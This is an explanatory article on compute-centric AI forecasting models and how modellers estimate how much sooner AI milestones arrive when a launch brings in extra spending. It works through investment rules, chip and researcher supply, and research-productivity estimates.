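# Simulating how a burst of AI spending or attention shifts AI arrival dates

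## What a simulated shift in an AI arrival date is

Compute-centric forecasting models use the computing power, money and research effort going into artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate when it will reach a given level of ability. Modellers can also use them to estimate how much sooner a given milestone would arrive if a product launch drew an extra $10 billion into AI. They run the model twice, with and without the extra money, and subtract one date from the other. The best-known launch of this kind is the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

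### Compute, efficiency and milestones

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at an early forecast. Experiment compute, written X, is the computing that researchers use to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats it as the only input to algorithmic progress, on the assumption that compute is a tighter constraint than researchers' labour. The same chips can be used to train a model or to run experiments, which produce knowledge that lets developers train later models with less compute.

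Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is how much capability a unit of training compute buys, relative to a base year. The research organisation Epoch AI mentions better filtering of training data as one source of gains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. After such an improvement a developer can reach the old level of capability with less compute, or a higher level with the same compute. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

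E = A × C

In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Suppose a laboratory trains one model in 2020 with 10²⁴ FLOP and another in 2025 with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 2020 as the base year, A is 1 for the older model and 10 for the newer one. Effective compute rises 500-fold, from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶, because the training run is 50 times larger and the algorithms are 10 times as efficient. A developer still using 2020 algorithms would need 5 × 10²⁶ actual FLOP to match the newer model.

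Davidson further splits training compute into FLOP per dollar and the dollars a developer spends on the largest training run. If prices and algorithms stay fixed, a 10% larger training budget gives 10% more effective compute.

Putting everything on one scale leaves out some relevant factors. Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), uses effective compute. According to its documentation, this measure omits the supply and quality of data and doesn't capture how an algorithmic improvement can help more at one scale of training than at another. The case for using it anyway is that few other factors have predicted AI progress as well.

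A milestone is a defined level of capability. One example that recurs in this literature is the Automated Coder from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It is an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all cognitive work. In a compute-centric model, each milestone corresponds to a threshold of effective compute, and the arrival date is the first date in a run when effective compute reaches that threshold. The models usually treat this process as smooth. In *GATE*, for example, developers add compute to the largest training run continuously. Real developers train and release models in steps, so a simulated shift of a few days may not make a real release come a few days earlier.

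### From event to date

The calculation follows a chain:

event → spending → chips and researchers → algorithms and training → capability → date

A launch leads investors, customers or rival firms to spend more, and that money goes to chips and researchers. *GATE* uses a price of about $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, the leading training chip when the paper appeared in March 2025. At that price, $10 billion buys about 330,000 chips, which could perform about 10²⁸ operations in a year (own calculation). That is an upper limit, since a working cluster also needs power, cooling and networking, and chip prices rise when everyone buys at once.

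Some of those chips serve users, which does not directly bring the next milestone closer. Others go into training and raise C as soon as a larger run is complete. The rest go to experiments, which raise A only after researchers have found something. Increases in C and A both raise effective compute, which raises capability, so the model crosses the threshold earlier. More capable AI also feeds back into this process by attracting more money, and it can take over part of the research.

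### Paired runs

The baseline run follows events as they happened, or as the modeller expects them to happen. The modeller keeps every parameter the same in the counterfactual run and changes only the event, removing a launch that took place or adding one that did not. The date shift is the difference between the two runs' arrival dates.

This difference is a separate quantity from a forecast, and in some respects it is less sensitive to the modeller's assumptions. In a toy case (own calculation), AI gives no help with research, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the milestone requires 1,000 times the current level, so it arrives in three years. If an event permanently raises effective compute by 10%, the milestone arrives log₁₀(1.1) = 0.041 years sooner, or about 15 days. If the milestone instead required a million times the current level, the forecast would double to six years,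 but the shift would still be 15 days, because the distance to the milestone is the same in both runs and cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. The shift does depend on the growth rate. If effective compute only tripled each year, the same 10% increase would bring the milestone forward by about 32 days.

Conversely, a forecast can move by years without any event causing it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the same team's previous model, mostly because the team changed how it modeled AI speeding up AI research. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. Both changes are revisions of belief, not estimates of how far some event moved the date itself.

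A launch can easily change both the arrival date and people's forecasts of it, which is one reason people confuse the two. It may move the date by bringing in money. It may also reveal that the technology was further along than outsiders had thought, which changes their forecasts but not the date.

Pairing also makes small shifts easier to detect. Forecasters usually run a model many times, drawing uncertain parameters at random, and the resulting dates vary widely. Eli Lifland, another forecaster on the AI Futures team, gave a personal range in December 2025 that ran from mid 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th, with a median of mid 2032. A two-week shift would be hard to detect in that spread if the modeller drew fresh parameters for each run. Both runs in a pair therefore have to use the same draw, and the output is a distribution of differences in arrival dates.

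### Pulse, level shift and faster growth

An "extra $10 billion" still doesn't fully describe an event, because it leaves open what happens to spending afterwards. A pulse is a temporary increase, after which spending returns to its old path. A level shift is a lasting proportional increase that leaves the growth rate unchanged. The event may also change the growth rate itself. The table shows an industry whose spending doubles each year, with $10 billion added in year 1 under each assumption.

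*Annual AI spending in billions of dollars (own calculation, illustrative figures)*

| Year | No event | Pulse | Level shift (10% higher) | Faster growth (2.2-fold a year) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 220 | 242 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 440 | 532 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 880 | 1,171 |
| Extra spending, years 1–4 | 0 | 10 | 150 | 556 |

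All three paths are identical in the first year, but by year 4 the extra spending differs by a factor of more than 50.

A pulse, a level shift and faster growth affect the arrival date in different ways. After a pulse, the training budget returns to where it would have been, so a milestone several years away arrives sooner only because of chips the money bought that are still in service and algorithms it helped researchers find earlier. A level shift gives a steady lead, like the 15 days in the toy case, plus whatever the additional research contributes. With faster growth, the lead widens every year, so it is larger for more distant milestones. If growth in the toy case went from tenfold to elevenfold a year, a milestone a factor of 1,000 away would arrive about 44 days sooner, and one a factor of a million away about 87 days sooner (own calculation).

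The table leaves out the possibility that a launch only makes investors spend money sooner than they had planned. In that case, a dip follows the pulse and the total barely changes. The counterfactual run has to include the money that would have come anyway, which nobody observes directly.

### The models

Using computing power to predict when advanced AI will arrive is an old idea. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. The modern line of models begins with Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra asked when a developer might be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.

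That splits into a requirement and a budget. For the requirement, Cotra estimated how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using biology as a guide. The lowest of the six estimates, or anchors, takes the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, and the highest takes all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them, their medians run from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra put most weight on three anchors in between, which assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as the brain. For these the formula is

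training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and KP^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before one can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ and P on 3 × 10¹⁴, but considered any H from one second to several years plausible. Varying H alone over that range moves the median requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

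Epoch AI describes the three trends Cotra projected for the budget. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The arrival date is the year in which the budget meets the requirement. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

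None of these trends responds to events. In the biological anchors model, algorithms improve on a fixed schedule regardless of research spending, so a modeller can add a burst of money only as a larger training budget. A burst that ended years before the milestone would therefore not shift the date.

The fixed schedule was also the weak point of the forecast. Cotra started from a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers cannot optimise directly for a task that no system yet performs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the expected 3.6-fold, and that most of the gap came from algorithms. By that account, the headline date was about twenty years too late. The same error has a much smaller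 absolute effect on a date shift. With steady growth and no feedback, a 10% level shift in effective compute moves the date by about 27 days at the expected growth rate and about 15 at the observed one (own calculation).

In Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, algorithms and hardware respond to research spending, and AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. With Cotra's distribution of training requirements, the median date for AGI was ten years earlier. *GATE*, a later model from Epoch AI, also determines investment within the model, by having an imagined planner choose the investment that makes consumption over time as valuable as possible.

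The AI Futures Model of December 2025 dropped the comparison with the brain. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model's original version set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder using measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. In most simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the larger part of the progress towards AGI comes from software. If that is right, an extra $10 billion may bring the arrival date forward more through research than through a bigger training run.

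## How a burst of attention becomes spending, chips and researchers

When a launch draws $10 billion into AI, the effect on arrival dates depends heavily on what investors do in later years. Modellers need a rule for that investment, and the rules in published models range from a fixed timetable to a planner who foresees the whole future.

Under a fixed timetable like Cotra's, an extra $10 billion attracts no further money and discourages none.

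Spending can also follow what AI earns. The simplest version makes investment a constant share of output, as in Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note*, from the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. The note describes an economy in which machines do all the work. Output is Y = q × K, where K is the stock of machines and q is the yearly output of one unit of them. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

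g = s × q − δ

With q at 0.5, s at 40% and δ at 5%, the stock of machines grows 15% a year (own calculation). If a one-off event adds 1% to the stock, output and investment also rise by 1%, and the stock stays 1% above its old path from then on (a level shift). Excitement alone has no effect under this rule, because owners reinvest the same share of output however promising AI looks.

### The wake-up rule

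In the Full Takeoff Model from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, governments and technology companies start out underestimating AI. At "wake-up", as Davidson calls it, they recognise that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy, and their spending then grows faster. By default, wake-up happens when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

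*Yearly growth rates in the Full Takeoff Model, and the lead from a wake-up one year earlier (last column: own calculation)*

| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Lead from waking up a year earlier |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Largest training run's share of the world's computing | 0% (after 2030) | 75% | 2.1-fold, until the share reaches its ceiling |
| Spending on hardware research | 5% | 17% | 13% |
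| Spending on software research | 20% | 25% | 5% |

The rates are continuous, so growth of 75% means multiplying by e^0.75, or about 2.1, each year. Davidson describes them as wild guesses. For hardware research, he looked at earlier surges: US defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, space research, starting from a small base, grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, and the chipmaker Nvidia's research spending grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021.

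Worldwide spending on computing grows 22% a year after wake-up. Davidson based that figure on how fast factories could expand, assuming that buyers would by then pay for as many chips as the industry could make. Spending is capped at 10% of gross world product for computing and 3% for hardware research, and any single training run can use at most about a tenth of the world's computing.

A small event before wake-up affects this model only through the money it brings, unless it triggers wake-up, which changes every growth rate in the table. Davidson warns in a footnote that scaling up training runs early might cause wake-up and so bring timelines forward by many years. The modeller therefore has to decide in advance whether a launch triggers wake-up, and that decision largely determines how far the simulated arrival date moves.

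Some of the lead from an earlier wake-up also disappears. If the largest training run can grow 10- to 100-fold by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, growth of 75% a year reaches that limit in three to six years (own calculation). After that, the share is the same in both simulations. The lead in hardware research lasts longer because Davidson puts the spending ceiling at about 35 times the current level, which leaves roughly 20 years of growth at 17% a year.

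*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the report for general readers, calls wake-up a discontinuity, though only the growth rate of spending changes suddenly, not the amount. Davidson worries that this makes the model too cautious, because real investors might raise research spending in one jump. A launch that brings in $10 billion within months is such a jump, so the modeller has to add it separately. The summary notes that the rush of investors had not yet happened when Davidson released the report in January 2023. A modeller who thinks it has happened since cannot use wake-up to represent a new launch, because wake-up happens only once in the model.

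The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* shows that wake-up comes in different years across the model's random runs. An event in a given year would therefore come after wake-up in some runs and long before it in others, and averaging across the runs would hide that difference.

### A planner who looks ahead

The planner in *GATE* divides each year's world output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital, and chooses the path that maximises

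∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth. β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and is 1.45 by default.

This planner already knows what AI will be worth, so a launch cannot draw more of its attention. Giving it $10 billion would also change little, because that is only about 0.009% of the $110 trillion of world output in the model's first year (own calculation). The planner has already invested in computing up to the point where another dollar would do as much good elsewhere, so it would spread the gift over everything, including consumption. To represent a burst of attention, the modeller has to change what the planner believes, and *GATE* has two optional features that allow this.

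When a firm makes a discovery, its rivals benefit too, so private investors put less into research than would be best for everyone. *GATE* imitates this by dividing research spending by a "wedge" when the planner estimates what research will achieve. The wedge is 8 by default, and users can set it anywhere from 2 to 20. The planner uses this underestimate to make one plan for the entire simulation, and doesn't revise it when research turns out better than expected. A modeller could represent an event by lowering the wedge, say from 8 to 7. But that would change the plan for every year, so it suits a permanent change in how investors see research better than a temporary burst of enthusiasm.

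The other feature makes the planner unsure how far AI can go. The planner considers several possible futures. In all but one, AI stops improving at some point, and the planner can't tell the futures apart until AI reaches one of those points. Suppose the planner thinks five futures are equally likely: AI gets stuck after automating 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of tasks, or it automates everything. At first the planner gives full automation a 20% chance. Once AI gets past 20% of tasks, the planner rules out one future and the chance rises to 25%. It then rises to 33%, 50% and finally 100% as AI passes 40%, 60% and 80% (own calculation).

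This is closer to how investors behave, but the planner learns only from larger training runs. If a company releases a public chatbot built on a model it has already trained, the planner gets no new evidence. Real investors learned a great deal from such a launch because they had not been following the technology. The modeller would have to enter that change of mind by hand, as a new set of probabilities.

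The uncertainty makes the planner invest less, though perhaps not dramatically less. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a simulation with both features switched on, along with a third that stops workers from moving to new tasks. World output was still growing 12% a year by the time AI had automated 40% of tasks.

### What can happen to an extra $10 billion

Investment elasticity is the percentage change in AI spending that follows a 1% change in whatever prompts it, such as revenue, capability or expected return. If a launch raises expected revenue by 5% and the elasticity is 2, spending rises by about 10%.

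If investment is a constant share of output, a 1% rise in output raises investment by 1%, which is an elasticity of 1. In the Full Takeoff Model, investment does not respond to a small event, except at the moment of wake-up. *GATE* has no fixed elasticity, because the response depends on the planner's choices and can differ from year to year. Neither model's response is estimated from how investors have reacted to past launches, and Davidson has called the lack of a profit motive in the Full Takeoff Model a significant weakness.

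The elasticity matters so much because extra spending this year can lead to extra spending next year. Suppose that 1% more spending this year raises next year's revenue by k%, and that investors spend ε% more for each 1% increase in revenue. Next year's spending then rises by about ε × k%. If ε × k is below 1, the extra spending shrinks over time as a share of the total. If it is exactly 1, the share stays constant, and if it is above 1, the share grows.

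The table applies this to the same doubling industry, which spends $100 billion in year 1. It also includes two cases in which the $10 billion adds less than it appears to.

*Extra AI spending in billions of dollars after an event brings in $10 billion (own calculation, illustrative figures)*

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grows (ε × k = 1.5) | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 | 400 |
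| Persists (ε × k = 1) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 150 |
| Fades (ε × k = 0.5) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Comes forward by a year | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Displaces $6 billion of other AI spending | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If k is 0.5, the first three rows correspond to elasticities of 3, 2 and 1. A modeller who doesn't know which of these is right can't estimate to within a factor of ten how much money the event brought in.

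Spending that only happens earlier than planned still has some effect, because the chips are in use a year earlier and researchers get their results sooner. When new spending displaces other spending, the effect depends on where the money came from. An investor who sells property to fund an AI laboratory adds the full amount to AI spending, but one who moves the money from another AI laboratory may add nothing to the industry's total.

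The same $10 billion is also a much smaller shock than it used to be. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' capital spending for 2025 at about $410 billion. At the projected 2026 rate of $725 billion a year, they would spend $10 billion in about five days (own calculation), though not all of it on AI.

### Does faster spending now mean slower growth later?

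Paul Christiano, who worked on language models at OpenAI until 2021, has argued that any acceleration of AI partly reverses itself. He first argued this in defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Critics said this work had sped up AI by making it more useful and profitable. Christiano answered that if AI looks worse than it is, people underinvest until they realise their mistake, then catch up quickly. An impressive product makes them realise it sooner, but leaves less of that rapid growth for later.

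Christiano illustrated this with rough numbers. If AI looks a year more advanced than it otherwise would, powerful AI might arrive half a year sooner. The gain is smaller than a year because progress also depends on things that a product launch speeds up less, such as better chips, newly trained researchers and companies learning to build products. The world therefore loses a year of preparation time now and gets half a year back later. He added that the world breaks even if a year close to the arrival of powerful AI is worth twice as much for safety work as a year now. Valuing later years more does not change the date shift, which is still six months.

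One mechanism in the Full Takeoff Model could produce such a reversal. Davidson estimated that in 2022 a developer could have made the largest training run 1,000 to 10,000 times bigger just by using a larger share of the world's existing chips. By 2030 he expected room for only a 10- to 100-fold increase, because spending on the largest run would rise about 400-fold while the world's computing grew about fivefold. Developers who scale up early use up this room sooner, and after that their training runs can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

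That works only if developers reach the limit before they reach the milestone. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes a similar distinction. Investing earlier doesn't change the top speed of the takeoff if investment reaches its maximum before AI progress takes off; otherwise, more investment makes the takeoff significantly faster.

Current spending gives a rough idea of which case applies. Davidson's ceiling of 10% of world output is about $11 trillion a year, or 15 times what the four big technology companies plan to spend in 2026. If their spending kept growing at the 2026 rate of 77%, it would reach the ceiling in about five years (own calculation). Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is mid 2028, before spending would reach the ceiling, so on that date the ceiling would not reverse anything. Lifland's median is mid 2032, after spending would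 reach it. Christiano's half is therefore more plausible if timelines are longer, at least where money is the constraint.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejected the argument, denying that anyone can separate revealing what AI can already do from making AI more capable. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning. Conjecture said that for a few years few people outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew of the technique, and that once it became public, laboratories trained models to use it and the models' abilities improved. Christiano disputed this history. He thought the technique had spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that almost no time had been lost through the delay.

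Conjecture also argued that progress grows exponentially at first, so a small push early on has large consequences later. A graph showed one curve slightly above another at the start and far above it by the end. One commenter asked for equations and actual numbers. By this commenter's reading, the "small" push in the graph was as much progress as the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. The commenter also wrote down the simplest version of the model:

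dC/dt = k × C

where C is capability and k is a constant. Doubling C today brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time, so compounding adds nothing to the date shift, as in the earlier toy case.

A defender of the essay replied that the graph was only there to build intuition, and offered an example. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment now and the money compounds at 20% a year, it will have added far more than $2 billion in ten years. This is true, as the total would be about $12.4 billion. But if all AI investment grows 20% a year and the $2 billion was 2% of it, the extra money will still be 2% of the total after growing sixfold in ten years, and investment will still be about 40 days ahead of where it would have been (own calculation).

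The commenter is right about exponential growth. The time gained from an early push grows over time only if the push also raises the growth rate. That could happen if investors respond strongly enough, as in the first row of the table above, or if better AI speeds up research. Conjecture may believe one of these is true, but its graph does not show it.

### Chips, factories and power

Money has no effect until it becomes hardware, and chip factories take years to build. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. Davidson found estimates of two to five years. Until new factories open, extra orders can raise output only by using spare capacity in existing ones. Once that runs out, AI companies have to outbid each other or take production capacity away from phones, cars and other products.

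Davidson's figure of 22% for growth in chip production is based on several weak precedents. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year towards the end of that period. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year, but manufacturers could convert existing factories to munitions, which is not possible for advanced chips. Davidson would have been surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%.

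Growth has since been much faster. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Davidson's central figure for chip production, combined with the recent improvement in computing per dollar of about 25% a year, would give growth of only 1.6-fold a year (own calculation). This may be partly because AI chips started as a small part of the industry and could grow by displacing other chips. Davidson noticed this in the data at the time and expected it to end once AI chips made up most of production. If so, supply will respond less to the next burst of money than it did to the last.

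*GATE* represents these limits with an adjustment cost, which makes hardware more expensive the faster the planner wants it. If the planner adds new computing power equal to a fraction x of the existing stock in a year, the bill is

I = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of computing power, and H is the computing power that a dollar buys when there is no rush. The number a (2 years by default) sets how fast the stock can grow before costs start to climb, and χ (4 by default) sets how steeply they climb. With these defaults, the last dollar's worth of hardware, measured at no-rush prices, costs $1.73 when the planner adds 10% to the stock in a year and $8 when it adds 50% (own calculation).

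An extra $10 billion therefore raises computing power by a smaller percentage than it raises spending. *GATE* starts with $200 billion a year of spending on computing, so $10 billion is a 5% increase. With the default starting values, it raises the amount of new computing power by 1.7%. This result depends somewhat on the existing stock, which *GATE* sets about ten times lower than outside estimates because owners are unlikely to turn all of their chips over to AI. With a stock ten times larger, the increase is 2.3% (own calculation). Either way, less than half of the extra spending becomes extra hardware. If the same proportion held at market prices, $10 billion would add the equivalent of 110,000 to 150,000 H100s, instead of the 330,000 it would buy at list price.

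These proportions depend on the exponent of 4, which is a judgement. Epoch AI chose it because the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand than ordinary industry, for which economists often use an exponent of 2. *GATE* also treats the adjustment cost as lost output. In a real market, much of a price increase goes to the chipmaker as profit, which it can use to expand. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson instead ignores the effect of demand on prices and treats a rise in spending as a rise in the number of chips, so the model overstates the effect of an extra $10 billion whenever chips are scarce.

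Delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back data centres, according to the International Energy Agency (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). If one of these is the bottleneck, buying more processors will not raise total computing power until suppliers fix it.

The hardware also wears out. *GATE* assumes that 30% of the stock fails or becomes obsolete each year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average. At that rate, about 41% of the chips from a pulse are still running after three years. If the world's stock has grown 2.5-fold a year, it is 16 times larger by then. A pulse that once added 1% to the world's computing power then adds less than 0.03% (own calculation). For a milestone more than a few years away,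 the pulse's remaining effect comes almost entirely from what researchers learned by using the chips.

### Researchers and their pay

People are even harder to scale up than chips. In *GATE*, 1% more money for research brings only 0.35% more research labour. Epoch AI cites no study for this figure and lets it vary from 0.25% to 1%. The model starts with 50,000 AI researchers who each cost $100,000 a year, or $5 billion in total. An extra $10 billion would triple that budget but increase research labour by only 47% (own calculation).

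Much of the rest would go into higher pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found this pattern in US government research funding (*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, 1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists grows slowly when pay rises, so much of any funding increase goes to higher wages for existing scientists. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Firms that received no government money also had to pay the higher wages, which reduced the research they could afford. A burst of money for one AI laboratory could likewise leave its competitors with fewer researchers.

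Scientists can change fields quickly when they have a strong reason to. Davidson points out that the number of papers on covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, but doubts that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as existing experts. Higher pay should also persuade more people to train for the work over several years. A lasting rise in spending therefore buys more research per dollar than a pulse of the same size, which ends before most of these people arrive.

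### Better hardware

Some of the money pays for research that makes future chips better. Davidson found that for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, each doubling of cumulative spending on semiconductor research went with 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar. For chips in general, the figure fell from 7.1 between 1970 and 2008 to 4.3 between 2008 and 2018, which is still a high return.

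If the whole $10 billion went into hardware research, it would add about 0.7% to the industry's cumulative research spending and raise computing per dollar by about 3.5%. The industry was spending about $80 billion a year on research in 2022, and its cumulative spending was growing about 5.4% a year, which implies a total of roughly $1.5 trillion. If investors bought chips instead, some of the money would still reach research. Semiconductor companies had revenues of about $550 billion and spent about $70 billion on research. If they spent the same share of an extra $10 billion on research, computing per dollar would rise by roughly 0.4% (own calculation).

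The benefit comes slowly, partly because better designs improve only chips made afterwards, whereas a better algorithm can run on every chip already in use. Cumulative spending also responds slowly to changes in yearly spending. If yearly spending suddenly started growing 17% a year, the cumulative total would be growing about 9% a year after five years and 12% after ten (own calculation). Davidson estimates that hardware would take more than ten years to reach its full new pace of improvement.

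The delay may be shorter for chips designed specifically for AI. Davidson guessed that research on these chips cost only a few billion dollars a year when he wrote the report, so $10 billion would have been a very large increase. He thought this narrower field mattered more in the short run, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. He expected the wider field to matter more later, when further progress requires new kinds of computing.

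## How research inputs become better algorithms

To describe how research improves algorithms, many compute-centric models use a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. If R is research input and θ is a constant that fixes the units, the law is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

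g_A = θ × R^λ / A^β

λ measures how strongly research input raises the pace of progress. Modellers usually expect it to be below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. If β were zero, a team of fixed size could keep A growing at the same percentage rate for ever, and a permanent increase in research would raise that rate permanently. With β above zero, a fixed team makes smaller and smaller percentage gains.

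Now suppose research input grows at a steady rate g_R. A can grow steadily only if R^λ / A^β stays constant, which means the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate:

λ × g_R = β × g_A, so g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

If research input triples every year, A also triples every year when r is 1, grows 1.6-fold a year when r is 0.4, and grows 52-fold a year when r is 3.6 (own calculation). Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research inside the model but keeps up its pace only while research input keeps growing.

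### Doubling research input

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and research input and algorithmic efficiency (A) both triple every year. An event then permanently doubles research input, which continues to triple every year from the higher level. A's growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 41%. This speedup fades as A moves further ahead of its old path, because new ideas become harder to find. Once A is twice as high as it would have been, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra research, and A grows at its old rate while staying at twice its old path.

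In general, multiplying research input by m multiplies A by m^r in the long run. How soon this happens depends on λ and β separately.

*Increase in algorithmic efficiency after a permanent doubling of research input, with r = 1 (own calculation)*

| λ and β | Jump in pace at the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 each | 19% | 19% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
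| 0.5 each | 41% | 38% | 78% | 93% | 100% |
| 1 each | 100% | 67% | 96% | almost 100% | 100% |

The three rows are nearly equivalent for a milestone ten years away, but for a milestone one year away, the last row gives more than three times the gain of the first.

A pulse has a much smaller lasting effect. If research input doubles for one year and then returns to its old path, A is 38% higher at the end of that year than it would have been without the pulse in the middle case, but only 12% higher two years later and 4% higher four years later (own calculation). Researchers keep everything they learned from the pulse, but it becomes a small part of the field's total knowledge as the field grows.

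### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compared this shortcut with more careful statistical methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change in thousands of games. For A, they converted Stockfish's rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into the speed-up that would have produced them. For research input, they used the number of tests the developers ran each day. They then fitted the law with random noise that allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it began using a neural network to evaluate positions.

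The estimates for four other fields each use a single long-run rate of improvement, and they measure research input by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Because there is so little data, each estimate starts from a very wide range of possible values, which the single observation then narrows.

*Estimates by Erdil and colleagues: for Stockfish, best fit and standard error; for the rest, median and 90% interval*

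| Field | Rate of improvement | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 55% a year | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.15 |
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.4 (0.3–6.0) | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.5 (0.3–6.7) | 1.0 (0.2–3.9) | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | doubles every 2 years | 2.1 (0.4–11.3) | 0.6 (0.1–2.9) | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
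| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.3 (0.2–5.8) | 1.3 (0.3–5.0) | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

The shortcut would have given 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times the fitted value. Even the fitted value assumes that tests cause progress. If developers run more tests when the program looks ready to improve, the prospect of progress is also causing tests, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for that.

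The estimate of r also depends on which input is measured. Someone studying chess programs could count the developers of the best few programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. When a field is young, the first group grows much faster, so counting it gives a lower r for the same progress.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the computer vision figure of 1.4 and adjusted it five times. They doubled it to 2.8 because a gain in training efficiency lets a developer train a more capable model as well as a cheaper one. They raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments does not grow in their scenario, and to 1.7 because researchers in that scenario never get larger machines to look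 for new ideas on. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as software approaches its limits. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 comes from dividing and multiplying this median of 1.2 by three.

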